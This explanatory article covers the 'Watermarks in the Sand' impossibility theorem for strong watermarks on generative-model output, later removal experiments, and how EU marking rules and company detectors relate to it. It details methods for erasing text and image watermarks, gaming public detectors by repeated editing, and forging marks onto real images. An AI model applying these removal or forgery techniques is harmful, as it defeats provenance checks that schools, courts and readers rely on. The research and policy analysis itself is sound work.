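# Hanlin Zhang and the impossibility of strong watermarking for generative models

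## What a strong watermark is and why the paper proves it impossible

Watermarking a generative model means altering how it produces text or images so that its outputs carry a hidden statistical signal that a detector can later recognise. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any such signal without lowering the quality of the output. Its lead author, Hanlin Zhang, is a machine-learning researcher who did his doctoral work at Harvard. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the 2024 version, with the same central theorem.

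### How a watermark hides in ordinary prose

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and then draws one at random, favouring tokens with higher scores. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add a step before each draw. The program feeds the previous token into a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The bonus tips the choice towards green when several words would do about equally well, but changes almost nothing when only one word will do, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

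The detector does not need the model. It needs only the splitting rule, with which it rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Suppose the green list always holds half the vocabulary. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will then land on green about half the time: in 100 tokens, around 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A text with 55 green tokens is unremarkable. A text with 70 lies four standard deviations above what chance predicts, so its z-score is 4. In general, for T tokens of which G are green, and a green list that holds a share γ of the vocabulary,

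z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Sixteen tokens that are all green give z = (16 − 8)/2 = 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which happens to unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000. In one of their tests, marked passages of 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words.

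Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate how hard such a mark is to remove by considering a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn two tokens red, the altered one and the one after it, because each token determines the green-red split for the next one. That leaves at least 600 green tokens and a z-score of about 6.3, far above the threshold.

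A weak watermark resists a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. An attacker with limited computing power could not remove a strong watermark by any kind of change without clearly lowering the output's quality. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result covers only strong watermarks, and they grant that weak ones have uses.

They also distinguish public schemes, in which anyone can run the detector, from secret-key schemes, in which the detector needs a key that the attacker lacks. Their proof covers secret-key schemes, the harder case for the attacker. It also assumes that the detector has access to the original prompt and that the watermark's designer can change the model's internals. These assumptions all favor the defender, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

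### What counts as removing a watermark

The proof depends on three definitions. One is the quality function Q(x, y), which grades an answer y to a prompt x between 0 and 1, using the same scale for human and machine answers.

The false positive rate is an upper bound on the chance that the detector flags an answer, for any prompt and answer fixed before the key is drawn at random. Because only the key is random, the definition requires no assumptions about how people write. A usable scheme needs a low rate, because a university that runs thousands of essays through a detector would otherwise routinely accuse innocent students.

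An erasure attack starts when the watermarked model, running with key k, answers prompt x with y. The attacker sees x and y but not k, and produces a new answer y′. The attack succeeds if the detector does not flag y′ and Q(x, y′) is at least Q(x, y). Because the detector flags even unrelated answers at its false positive rate, the best success rate an attacker can expect is one minus that rate.

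y′ does not have to mean the same as y. Earlier attacks mostly tried to paraphrase, but Zhang and colleagues think this misdescribes what attackers want. A student who asked for an essay needs only one that would get the same grade. Allowing the meaning to change also matters for the mathematics, because an attacker who had to preserve it could never remove some watermarks. For example, a model writing a story can choose the characters' names, and a watermark could be hidden in them. If the prompt had dictated the names, the model could not have used them to carry a signal.

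The definition fits the student better than it fits someone who needs a particular text, such as one that makes a specific argument in a specific order. The theorem leaves open whether a watermark could survive every edit that preserves the text's meaning.

### The two assumptions and the proof

The attacker's first tool is a quality oracle, a way to compute Q for any answer. The oracle only needs to distinguish quality up to the level of the watermarked model's own outputs. Zhang and colleagues justify assuming such an oracle with the rule of thumb that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and note that the attacker could ask the watermarked model to grade answers.

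The other tool is a perturbation oracle, which makes a small random change to an answer, such as replacing a few words. The change may often make the answer worse. The proof requires only that the change has some probability above zero of preserving the quality of any answer, and that chains of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

Let q be the quality of the marked answer. The possible answers of quality at least q form the points of a graph, with an arrow from one point to another if a single perturbation can turn the first answer into the second. The attacker starts at the marked answer and repeatedly applies the perturbation oracle, moving to the new answer if it scores at least q and staying put otherwise. This produces a random walk that stays among answers of quality at least q.

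By a standard theorem, a random walk on a graph settles into a single long-run distribution, whatever its starting point, if the graph is irreducible (every point can be reached from every other) and aperiodic (the walk does not cycle with a fixed period). That distribution depends on the graph, which is determined by the perturbation oracle the attacker chose without knowing the key. After enough steps, the attacker's answer is therefore practically independent of the key, and the detector flags such answers no more often than its false positive rate.

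Suppose, for example, that a prompt has 1,000 acceptable answers and each key marks 10 of them at random. Any given answer is marked under 1 key in 100, so the false positive rate is 1%. The watermarked model always replies with one of the 10 answers its key marks. The attacker starts from that answer without knowing which other nine are marked. Once the walk is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 answers, it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being at a marked one, so the attacker escapes detection 99% of the time.

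The walk need not visit all answers equally often. Suppose it spends 30% of its time on one answer. The attacker would often be caught if the key marked that answer, but only 1 key in 100 does, so the chance of being caught, averaged over all keys, is still 1%.

The independence from the key also requires that an output's quality carry no information about the key, as one would expect of a watermark designed not to affect quality. The walk's floor is the quality of the marked answer, which a key could in principle control. For example, a scheme's key could pick one of 100 grades, make the model answer at exactly that grade, and flag every answer with that grade. The false positive rate is again 1%. But if answers become much rarer as grades rise, most answers at or above the floor have exactly the floor's grade, so the walk will usually end on a flagged answer.

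### How often the attack succeeds

In Theorem 2, Zhang and colleagues show that the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − false positive rate)/2. The number of calls to the perturbation oracle is on the order of the mixing time divided by the probability that a change preserves quality. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walk's position hardly depends on where it started. In Corollary 1, where the false positive rate is one tenth and changes preserve quality half the time, the attack succeeds with a probability of about 9/20.

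The loss of one half comes from a modest assumption. Theorem 2 requires the graph of good answers to be well connected only when the floor is at or above the median quality of the model's outputs. If the marked answer happens to fall in the lower half, the theorem promises nothing. Theorem 6 replaces the median with any percentile v, and the success rate becomes a product of four factors:

(1 − v/100) × (1 − false positive rate) × (1 − distance from convergence) × (chance of collecting enough accepted steps).

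With the 5th percentile, a false positive rate of 1% and a walk within 1% of its long-run distribution, the attack succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.93, if it makes enough queries to be nearly certain of getting the accepted steps it needs. That takes only slightly more queries than the average number required. If the walk needs 1,000 accepted steps and half of all changes pass, then 2,200 attempts yield 1,100 accepted steps on average with a standard deviation of about 23, so a shortfall is very unlikely. The main drawback is that the better figure requires a stronger assumption, since the graph must now be well connected for lower floors too.

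### Where the argument is exposed

The theorem is conditional, and the condition that carries most weight is the mixing time. Zhang and colleagues call the attacker efficient, but they do not prove that the walk mixes quickly on real text. They quote a general bound, under which the number of steps is at most of the order of

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π × d)).

Here π is the smallest long-run probability of any answer, d is the permitted distance from convergence, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. The closer g is to 1, the longer the starting point matters.

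Even if all 50,000²⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens were acceptable and equally likely, the logarithm would be only about 2,200, so the bound depends mainly on g. If 1 − g is one hundredth, the bound is about 200,000 steps. If it is one trillionth, the bound is about two quadrillion steps, too many for the attack to be practical. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues point out in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) that nobody can compute g for a graph of this size. Their experiments, described in the next section, suggest slow mixing.

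The attack can also fail if quality-preserving changes don't connect the good answers. Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of linear equations whose solution must appear in a prescribed format, so the attacker has no quality-preserving change to make. Zhang and colleagues reply that these answers can't be watermarked either, because a watermark needs many good answers from which the key selects a small fraction. They believe that where many good answers exist, the attacker can use them too.

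The reply handles the single-answer case, but even when there are many good answers, small changes may not connect them. Suppose the 1,000 acceptable answers in the toy case form 100 islands of 10, with no path of small acceptable changes from one island to another, and each key marks one whole island. The false positive rate is still 1%, but the walk can't remove the watermark because it never leaves the island of 10 marked answers where it started.

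Harel-Canada and colleagues think that real prompts may have good answers that small edits cannot connect without passing through bad ones. Suppose somebody asks for a story, and *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are two excellent answers. A series of small edits leading from one to the other would have to pass through blends of the two, and under a strict standard many of those blends would be too muddled to count as good. The reply from Zhang and colleagues therefore works best against schemes like the green list, which rely on local choices between near-equivalent words, and is weaker against a watermark embedded in the plot.

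Harel-Canada and colleagues themselves mention ways to avoid the problem, such as tolerating brief dips in quality or making larger edits. The edits can't be too large, though, because an attacker who could replace a whole answer with a new one of equal quality wouldn't need the watermarked model, and the theorem would be trivial. The theorem is interesting because it applies to attackers who are weaker than the model they attack.

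### Why stronger models might help the attacker

Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) argue in *Watermarking in the Sand*, a plain-language account of the work, that the balance will shift towards the attacker as models improve. A more capable model can judge quality better and edit more flexibly, but its added capability does not make a signal easier to embed. An attacker can also use a watermarked model as the judge without the watermark interfering, because a watermark needs room for choice and a yes-or-no verdict leaves hardly any.

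Zhang and colleagues add a thought experiment. If a prompt has N good answers, adding a condition that each answer has about a 1-in-N chance of meeting leaves one good answer on average. The condition is that a certain hash of the answer falls below a certain value. A model able to obey the extended prompt has no freedom left to place a watermark. In the toy case, a 1-in-1,000 condition would reduce the 1,000 acceptable answers to about one, which would carry the watermark only by chance. Models in November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions, and Zhang and colleagues present the idea as intuition, not as an attack.

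The forecast depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption, made "without formal proof", that checking is no harder than writing. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, whose training rewards plausible continuations and includes few examples of drafts with criticism attached. If they are right, a model could improve at writing faster than at judging, and the attacker would gain less than Zhang and colleagues expect.

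### An exact threshold without oracles

Three of the six authors, Francati, Venturi and Ateniese, returned to the problem with two new colleagues and without Zhang, Edelman or Barak. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), they treat a watermark as a secret string of symbols from an alphabet of size q. They find that an attacker must corrupt a share of 1 − 1/q of the symbols before detection becomes impossible. For a string of bits, that share is one half.

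The proof replaces every symbol with one drawn at random from the alphabet of q symbols. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so on average a share 1 − 1/q of the positions changes. The result is a purely random string. A robust detector would have to flag it as a corrupted watermark, but a detector with few false positives would have to treat it as unrelated, so no detector can have both properties. The threshold is tight because Francati and colleagues construct a code that, for long strings, withstands any corruption rate below it. In their code, the key is itself the marked string, and the detector flags any string close enough to the key.

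The 2023 theorem depends on both oracles and on mixing, and it does not specify how much of an output must change. The 2025 theorem does specify this and needs no oracles, but it covers only attackers who alter each symbol independently, and it does not guarantee that the corrupted output will still be good. How much it rules out also depends on the size of the alphabet. A scheme that hides bits fails once an attacker scrambles more than half of them. If the symbols are whole tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the threshold is 99.998%, so an attacker would have to replace nearly the entire text.

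## Experiments on removing watermarks

The theorem assumes that the random walk mixes quickly. Nobody can calculate whether it does on real text, so only experiments can show how well the attack works in practice. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text schemes and two image schemes. The average detection score fell below the conventional threshold for all three text schemes. In 2025, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles ran a larger test with human readers, in which similar attacks usually failed.

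### The original tests on text

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the first 20 tokens of a news article and had it write the next 200. They tested three watermarks. KGW is the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Unigram is a variant of KGW whose designers proved that it withstands a limited number of edits. EXP leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys. A small language model proposed changes to the text, and a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers, did most of the quality checking.

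| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4 quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

Zhang and colleagues aimed for an average z-score below 1.645, the level that 5% of unmarked texts exceed by chance. This is a demanding target for the attacker, since KGW's designers flag a text only when its z-score is above 4.

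GPT-4, which was not used in these attacks, compared each attacked text with its original. Each comparison scored +1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred the attacked text, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. KGW's score of −0.088 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the attacked text by about 9 in every 100 comparisons. Slight preferences count as zero, so the score would not reflect minor damage, even if widespread.

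In one printed example, a story about the American football player Hakeem Butler, the attack lowers the z-score from 7.34 to 0.52 while GPT-4's score stays at zero throughout. But the details of the story change. In the original, Butler travels to Indianapolis by bus from the middle of Iowa. In later versions he drives there from Iowa City, then from Sioux City, then from Marshalltown, and the words attributed to him change too. The last version also repeats itself clumsily: "Butler, though, is different. He is different." The changed details don't matter to the attacker in the theorem, who needs an equally good answer and not the same one, but the example also shows that GPT-4 can judge texts equal in quality despite factual changes and clumsy repetition.

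Longer texts did not protect the watermark from the attack. KGW's score on untouched text kept rising with length beyond 400 tokens, while its score on attacked text levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues had the small editing model write 40 continuations on its own to check that it could not have written the articles itself. GPT-4 rated the watermarked text much better in all 40 cases, regardless of the order of the two texts. The result therefore depended on the quality checks.

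### The image tests

Zhang and colleagues also attacked two image watermarks. Stable Signature builds the mark into the part of the generator that produces the final pixels. Invisible Watermark, the default for the Stable Diffusion family of image models, hides the mark in an image's frequency pattern. Their detectors report a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would score as high by chance. The attacks raised the average p-value from about 6 in a million to 0.059 for Stable Signature, and from about 18 in a million to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark. GPT-4's quality scores were −0.088 and −0.138, respectively.

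Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the models that made them. They changed "Generative Models" in the paper's title to "Language Models" for the 2024 conference version.

### What the original design cannot show

The GPT-4 scores in the text tests cover only successful attacks, so they leave out any attack that failed because every promising edit damaged the text. The averages also hide failures. KGW's average of 1.63 is just under the threshold of 1.645, but many individual texts could still be above it.

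The experimenters also had detector scores for intermediate versions, which the theorem's attacker lacks. They stopped once a version's score fell below the threshold, whereas an attacker without the key would have to guess when to stop. They also describe a stopping rule that works without the detector. Before the attack, they discarded low-quality watermarked texts, such as very repetitive ones, reasoning that better models would not produce them.

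GPT-3.5 checked some edits for errors that the reward model missed. This weakens the claim that the attacker is weaker than the watermarked model, because an attacker with access to GPT-3.5 could have asked it to write the article. The control with 40 texts rules out that shortcut only for the editing model. The experiments are best read as showing that the attack can work on the schemes and the small model of 2023, and they do not establish how often it works.

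### The UCLA experiments

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the success rate in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, released in May 2025 and presented at a computational linguistics conference that July. They used a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce 270 watermarked texts for education, journalism and creative writing, with prompts ranging from open to narrow. Besides KGW, they tested SIR, which chooses its green tokens by the meaning of the preceding text, and Adaptive, which places its signal only where the model has many plausible next words. They attacked each scheme with seven kinds of edit, ranging from single words to whole documents.

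Harel-Canada and colleagues tested mixing by taking two different answers to the same prompt, editing one of them hundreds of times, and asking a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the result would no longer depend on the starting answer, and the model could only guess. They traced the edited text to its origin in all 4,555 tests. Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin in 98.84% of them, and two stronger models identified it in the remaining 53, where Llama had given contradictory answers. No model gave the wrong answer twice in a row, which would happen in a quarter of all tests with random guessing.

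The group then examined the quality oracle. People compared 795 edited texts with their originals, without knowing which was which, and the researchers measured how well automatic judges reproduced those verdicts. The measure was F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the judge's approvals that people agree with, and recall is the share of the truly acceptable edits that the judge approves. F1 is their harmonic mean:

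F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the human verdicts, reached an overall F1 of 77.4%. For comparison, a judge that approves 100 edits, 80 of them correctly, and wrongly rejects another 20 has a precision and recall of 80%, and therefore an F1 of 80%.

A wrong approval is worse for an attacker than a wrong rejection, because it damages the text rather than just wasting a step. Llama-3.1-70B, the watermarked model, had an F1 of only 66.9%, but people agreed with 84.6% of its approvals, compared with 74.5% for the judge with the best F1. This gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that an attacker could use the watermarked model as the judge, although about 15% of its approvals were wrong, which is still a high rate for an attack that depends on many approvals.

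In the removal test itself, the final text escaped detection in 26.1% of cases, averaged over all 21 combinations of scheme and edit. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 successful results per combination with the originals. After the researchers discounted the texts that the volunteers found worse, the success rate fell to 10.5%. The averages conceal large differences between the schemes:

| Scheme | Mark removed, average of seven kinds of edit | Mark removed and quality kept, average | Mark removed and quality kept, most successful kind |
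|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10.3% | 4.5% | 18.1% |
| SIR | 43.8% | 16.7% | 48.6% |
| KGW | 24.3% | 10.2% | 22.7% |

The last column is a better guide to the threat than the overall 10.5%, because a real attacker would not choose among the seven kinds of edit at random. Even in that column, no attack succeeded more than half the time.

### How far the challenge reaches

The tracing result is weaker evidence for watermarks than it appears. Convergence guarantees removal, but a watermark can also disappear earlier. When the group edited SIR's texts sentence by sentence, the mark disappeared in 74.7% of cases, although every text remained traceable. A model can match an edited report on a climate summit to its source by topic, names or structure, and these features can remain long after a watermark carried by word choices has disappeared.

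The tracing result undermines the theorem's guarantee for attacks of this length. If the walk has not converged, the theorem no longer implies that the attack works on every scheme, so each watermark has to be tested separately. The low removal rates for Adaptive show that the attack does not work well on every scheme.

The 10.5% figure depends heavily on the judge that guided the edits. The best judge was too expensive, so the group used a cheaper reward model with an F1 of 69.8%, and people disagreed with about a third of its approvals. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attack viable. Their judges were models from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Hanlin Zhang has also studied whether models can check their own output reliably.

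The human review was small. For sentence edits on SIR, volunteers judged 13 of 20 texts at least as good as the originals. Given sampling error alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Most volunteers had scientific or technical backgrounds, and none had special training in language. Readers comparing two equally good texts will also sometimes prefer the original by chance, and every such choice counted against the attack.

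The two teams also defined success differently. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a text as clean if its score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, which is slightly easier for the attacker than a z-score of 1.645. But they scored the text at the end of the walk, while Zhang's team could stop at a favourable moment. When Harel-Canada's team used the lowest score reached at any point, the removal rate rose from 26.1% to 36.4%, before any human review. This narrows the gap between the two studies but does not close it. Zhang and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply.

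### Separate islands of good answers

Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that good answers form separate clusters that small edits cannot connect, in which case longer walks might not help. They compare this to ordinary writing, in which people who write one character at a time pass through many half-formed words and sentences before they reach a good one. An attacker who rejects every such intermediate state may never get far from the starting text.

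The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly, because the text would remain traceable whether the walk was confined to an island or just slow. The group designed one kind of edit, a two-stage rewrite of the document, partly to jump between islands. After human review, it succeeded in 29.4% of cases against SIR but in only about 3% against KGW and Adaptive, so it did not clearly solve the problem.

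Islands would also protect a watermark only if edits within an island could not remove it. A watermark hidden in the plot might survive such edits, but one carried by the choice between near-synonyms would not.

### Program code

In an appendix to *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality oracle cannot exist for code. (The first author is Gehao Zhang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, not Hanlin Zhang.) They rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Even for the request "Generate a program that halts", a perfect judge would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They add that approximate checking takes a lot of computing time. One established benchmark allows an hour per task to generate 1,000 additional test inputs, even with a correct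 solution to work from.

The objection rules out a perfect, universal judge, which the 2023 theorem formally assumes, but an attacker can manage with less. For example, a student whose assignment has to pass a fixed set of tests needs only a program that passes them, and running those tests is easy. The objection is stronger for software such as a web server, whose speed and reliability matter under conditions that no short test covers.

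The rest of *Disappearing Ink* favours the attacker. Software can rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, so the attacker does not need a separate judge. The team tested three code watermarks on two language models and two programming languages. They measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. After rewriting, these probabilities clustered around 0.5, and for each language at least one rewriting tool brought all of them below 0.6.

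Rewriting of this kind cannot change how a program behaves, and it cannot reach every program that behaves the same, so the acceptable programs fall into separate islands. According to the team's mathematical argument, the mark still disappears if each island contains marked and unmarked programs in the usual proportions. The team tested this condition on 1,620 islands, and it held in 96.11% of them. It would fail for a watermark hidden in features that rewriting doesn't change, such as which functions a program calls from outside libraries, and the team sketches such a design as a more robust alternative.

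### Tests from 2026

*Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the random walk with other removal methods on five text watermarking schemes. With detectors set to flag 5% of unmarked texts, the random walk reduced the detection rate from 84–96% to 24–57%. It also lowered text quality from 4.10 to 3.61 on a writing benchmark and took about ten times as long as ordinary generation. The best of the newer methods weakened detection more than the random walk did on four of the five schemes, with better quality and in less time.

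Other tests used paraphrasing, which preserves the text's meaning, something the theorem does not require of an attacker. *VOW* (2026) introduces a new way to verify text watermarks and reports that no scheme remained reliably detectable after a recent language model paraphrased the text. This included the new scheme, which makes the finding more credible because its designers had reason to hope for a better result. They conclude that a positive detection is informative only for relatively intact text.

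There is less evidence on watermarks in commercial use. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examines whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court, and includes SynthID, the text watermark that Google has deployed. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from every KGW and Unigram text in which the detector had initially found it, and from 58 of 59 SynthID texts. But the SynthID test used an open-source version in a configuration that detected only 20% of watermarked texts before any attack. A watermark that faint is easy to remove, and the result is weak evidence about Google's own service. Published tests of the live systems appear to be lacking.

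*SAMark* (2026) reports a more favourable result for defenders, using a watermark tied to a passage's meaning instead of its exact words. As paraphrasing became more aggressive, SynthID's detection rate dropped from 23.8% to 10.4%, while the new scheme's rate hardly changed. The scheme's designers ran the test themselves. Their attackers had to preserve the meaning, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

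In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues tested four research schemes for watermarking images from models that build an image piece by piece. In most cases they could remove the watermark with limited loss of quality, without access to the original model or the secret key. They switched off one scheme's protection against rotation and similar changes, so they did not test its full defences. They could also copy a watermark from a single image onto unrelated photographs, which would lead a detector to label authentic pictures as AI-generated.

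Designers of image watermarks have proved security against narrower threats. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves that an attacker who repeatedly queries the detector learns almost nothing about the fixed part of its secret. The random walk in the 2023 theorem never queries the detector, so limiting what the detector reveals does not stop it.

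## What the result means for laws that require AI content to be marked

Edelman and colleagues ended their 2023 account of the theorem with advice to policymakers. They expected watermarks to fail against a determined attacker, and they wanted future regulation to be based on realistic assessments of what watermarks can achieve. But they wrote that weak watermarks can still be useful, for example to stop developers from accidentally training models on AI-generated text.

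The theorem supports only part of this advice. It gives regulators good reason not to demand a mark that nobody can remove. But it doesn't establish how many people will try to remove one, how much effort they will make, or how much harm they will do if they succeed. The value of a marking law depends mostly on those questions, which the authors answer by judgement rather than proof.

### What EU law requires

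Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers, the companies that build and supply generative systems, to add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text their systems generate or manipulate. According to the European Commission's guide to the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible".

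The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus introduced this delay (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the duty to label text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can publish a machine-written article without a label, although the provider must still put a hidden mark in the text.

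The words "as far as technically feasible" keep Article 50(2) compatible with the theorem. If the Act required a mark that survived every attack, and the theorem's assumptions held, no provider could comply. The Act instead requires providers to do what current technology allows. A company could not use the theorem to excuse a poor watermark, because the theorem does not rule out marks that survive light editing.

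The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026. It adds no obligations to the Act, but companies that sign it get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories will make their marks non-removable to the best of their abilities, test them before releasing a system, and provide a way to detect them. In this context, "robust" means that a solution performs well under various conditions. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, quotes a passage requiring a mark to be "difficult" to separate from the content, which is a much weaker requirement than making separation impossible.

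*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study that the Commission ordered while experts were drafting the code, proposes one way to measure that difficulty. Its five-point scale for weak watermarks is based on how many words an editor can change before the detection rate falls below 80%. A watermark earns the top grade if it lasts until 40% to 50% of the words have changed.

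Puccetti also ran an illustrative test of six schemes on two small models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human texts. The detectors caught 96% to 100% of marked 200-token passages. When half the words were replaced with synonyms, detection ranged from 99.5% for the best combination of scheme and model to 48% for the worst. Regulators could therefore set an achievable standard well above what the weakest schemes offer.

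Puccetti cites both the 2024 version of Zhang's paper and the UCLA retest. The Commission published the study with a notice that the views are the author's own, so the citation does not mean the Commission has officially accepted the theorem.

The study finds that no single method meets all of the Act's requirements. If a watermark survives heavy editing, a forger can change what a marked text says and the provider will still appear responsible for it. Signed metadata, a record attached to a file, is hard to forge but easy to delete. Puccetti recommends using both methods for general-purpose text, but acknowledges that an attacker can still delete the metadata and then alter the watermarked words.

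### What companies have deployed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained its approach in *How Claude's text watermark works* on 14 August 2026. The company says it uses a version of Google's SynthID and marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. It also says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely but that a complete rewrite will. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, went further than the company did. Anthropic started with new models and added older ones over the following months.

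OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own text watermark in October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company's published figures support this. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector, set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

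The 17% in Rijo's headline is the most important number for the law. A weak watermark is supposed to withstand limited edits such as changing a quarter of the words. An attacker facing this mark doesn't need a quality oracle or a long random walk.

The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Responding to Anthropic's announcement, Stan (2026) objects in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that Claude marks proofread text anyway, because a watermark built into the model works the same way whether Claude writes a full draft or corrects a comma. Anthropic replies that the mark exists only in words Claude chooses. If Claude returns a page with five corrections, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and five choices are probably too few for the mark to be detected.

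The reply works for help with commas but not for heavier help. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation carries a full mark even if a person wrote the original. At some level of help between these two, the mark becomes detectable on work that its author would reasonably call their own. This matters to many writers. The think tank CEPA cites an estimate that about four people speak English as an additional language for every native speaker, and AI can help them write it better. Puccetti adds that the Act does not define assistive use.

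On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in the EUobserver article *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to the family of watermarks that includes SynthID, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detectors for the public.

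The companies have built detectors but restrict who can use them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the groups eligible for a private preview, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. It says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

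Security is another reason for caution because, as Goedecke points out, anyone with a public detector can keep editing a text until the result comes back negative. Restricting access to the detector, however, means that the people most likely to encounter a marked text cannot check it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff adds that nobody can independently confirm a result when only the provider holds the key.

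Even if every detector were open, checking a text could still be impractical. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own key, so a reader would have to query 100 systems to check one post. Puccetti suggests a central service that would forward a text to every participating provider. This would save the reader the work but require the providers to cooperate.

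### Keeping AI text out of training data

A developer collecting web pages to train a model may want to leave out text that its own earlier models wrote. Few people will try to defeat this filtering by removing the watermark, because most people who post AI output don't care whether a future training run includes it.

A weak watermark is enough here, which is why Edelman and colleagues chose this example. Errors also do little harm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the developer loses 1% of its human material, and nobody is accused of anything. The main limitation is that a developer can recognise only marks for which it has the key. Short passages and heavily edited pages will also get through, but the filter is still useful if it removes most of the rest.

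### Catching student cheating

The attacker here is a student who wants a good grade and has a few minutes to spare. A weak watermark will catch students who hand in a model's answer unchanged, but it will miss many who ask another model to reword the answer, which takes little more effort than copying.

A false positive now harms a person. If a university checks 10,000 essays by students who used no AI, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10 false accusations. The 1% rate in OpenAI's published tests produces about 100. Suppose the university also receives 1,000 AI-written essays in which students have changed a quarter of the words. If the 17% detection rate applied to essays, the detector would catch 170 of these and wrongly flag 100 of the others, so 37% of the accusations would be false. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false accusations but miss more AI-written essays.

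Checking every provider's watermark would produce more false positives. If 100 detectors each had a false positive rate of 0.1% and made errors independently, the chance of at least one flagging a given human essay would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. About 950 of the 10,000 innocent students would then be flagged. To keep the total near 10, each detector would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000. Puccetti says providers could set rates as low as one in a million.

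Even a correct detection doesn't prove cheating. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reports the company's warning that the detector may flag text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. These cases don't count as false positives, because the text does contain the mark. A university could reasonably treat a detected mark as a reason to ask a student how they wrote an essay, but it would need other evidence to punish them.

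### Tracing disinformation

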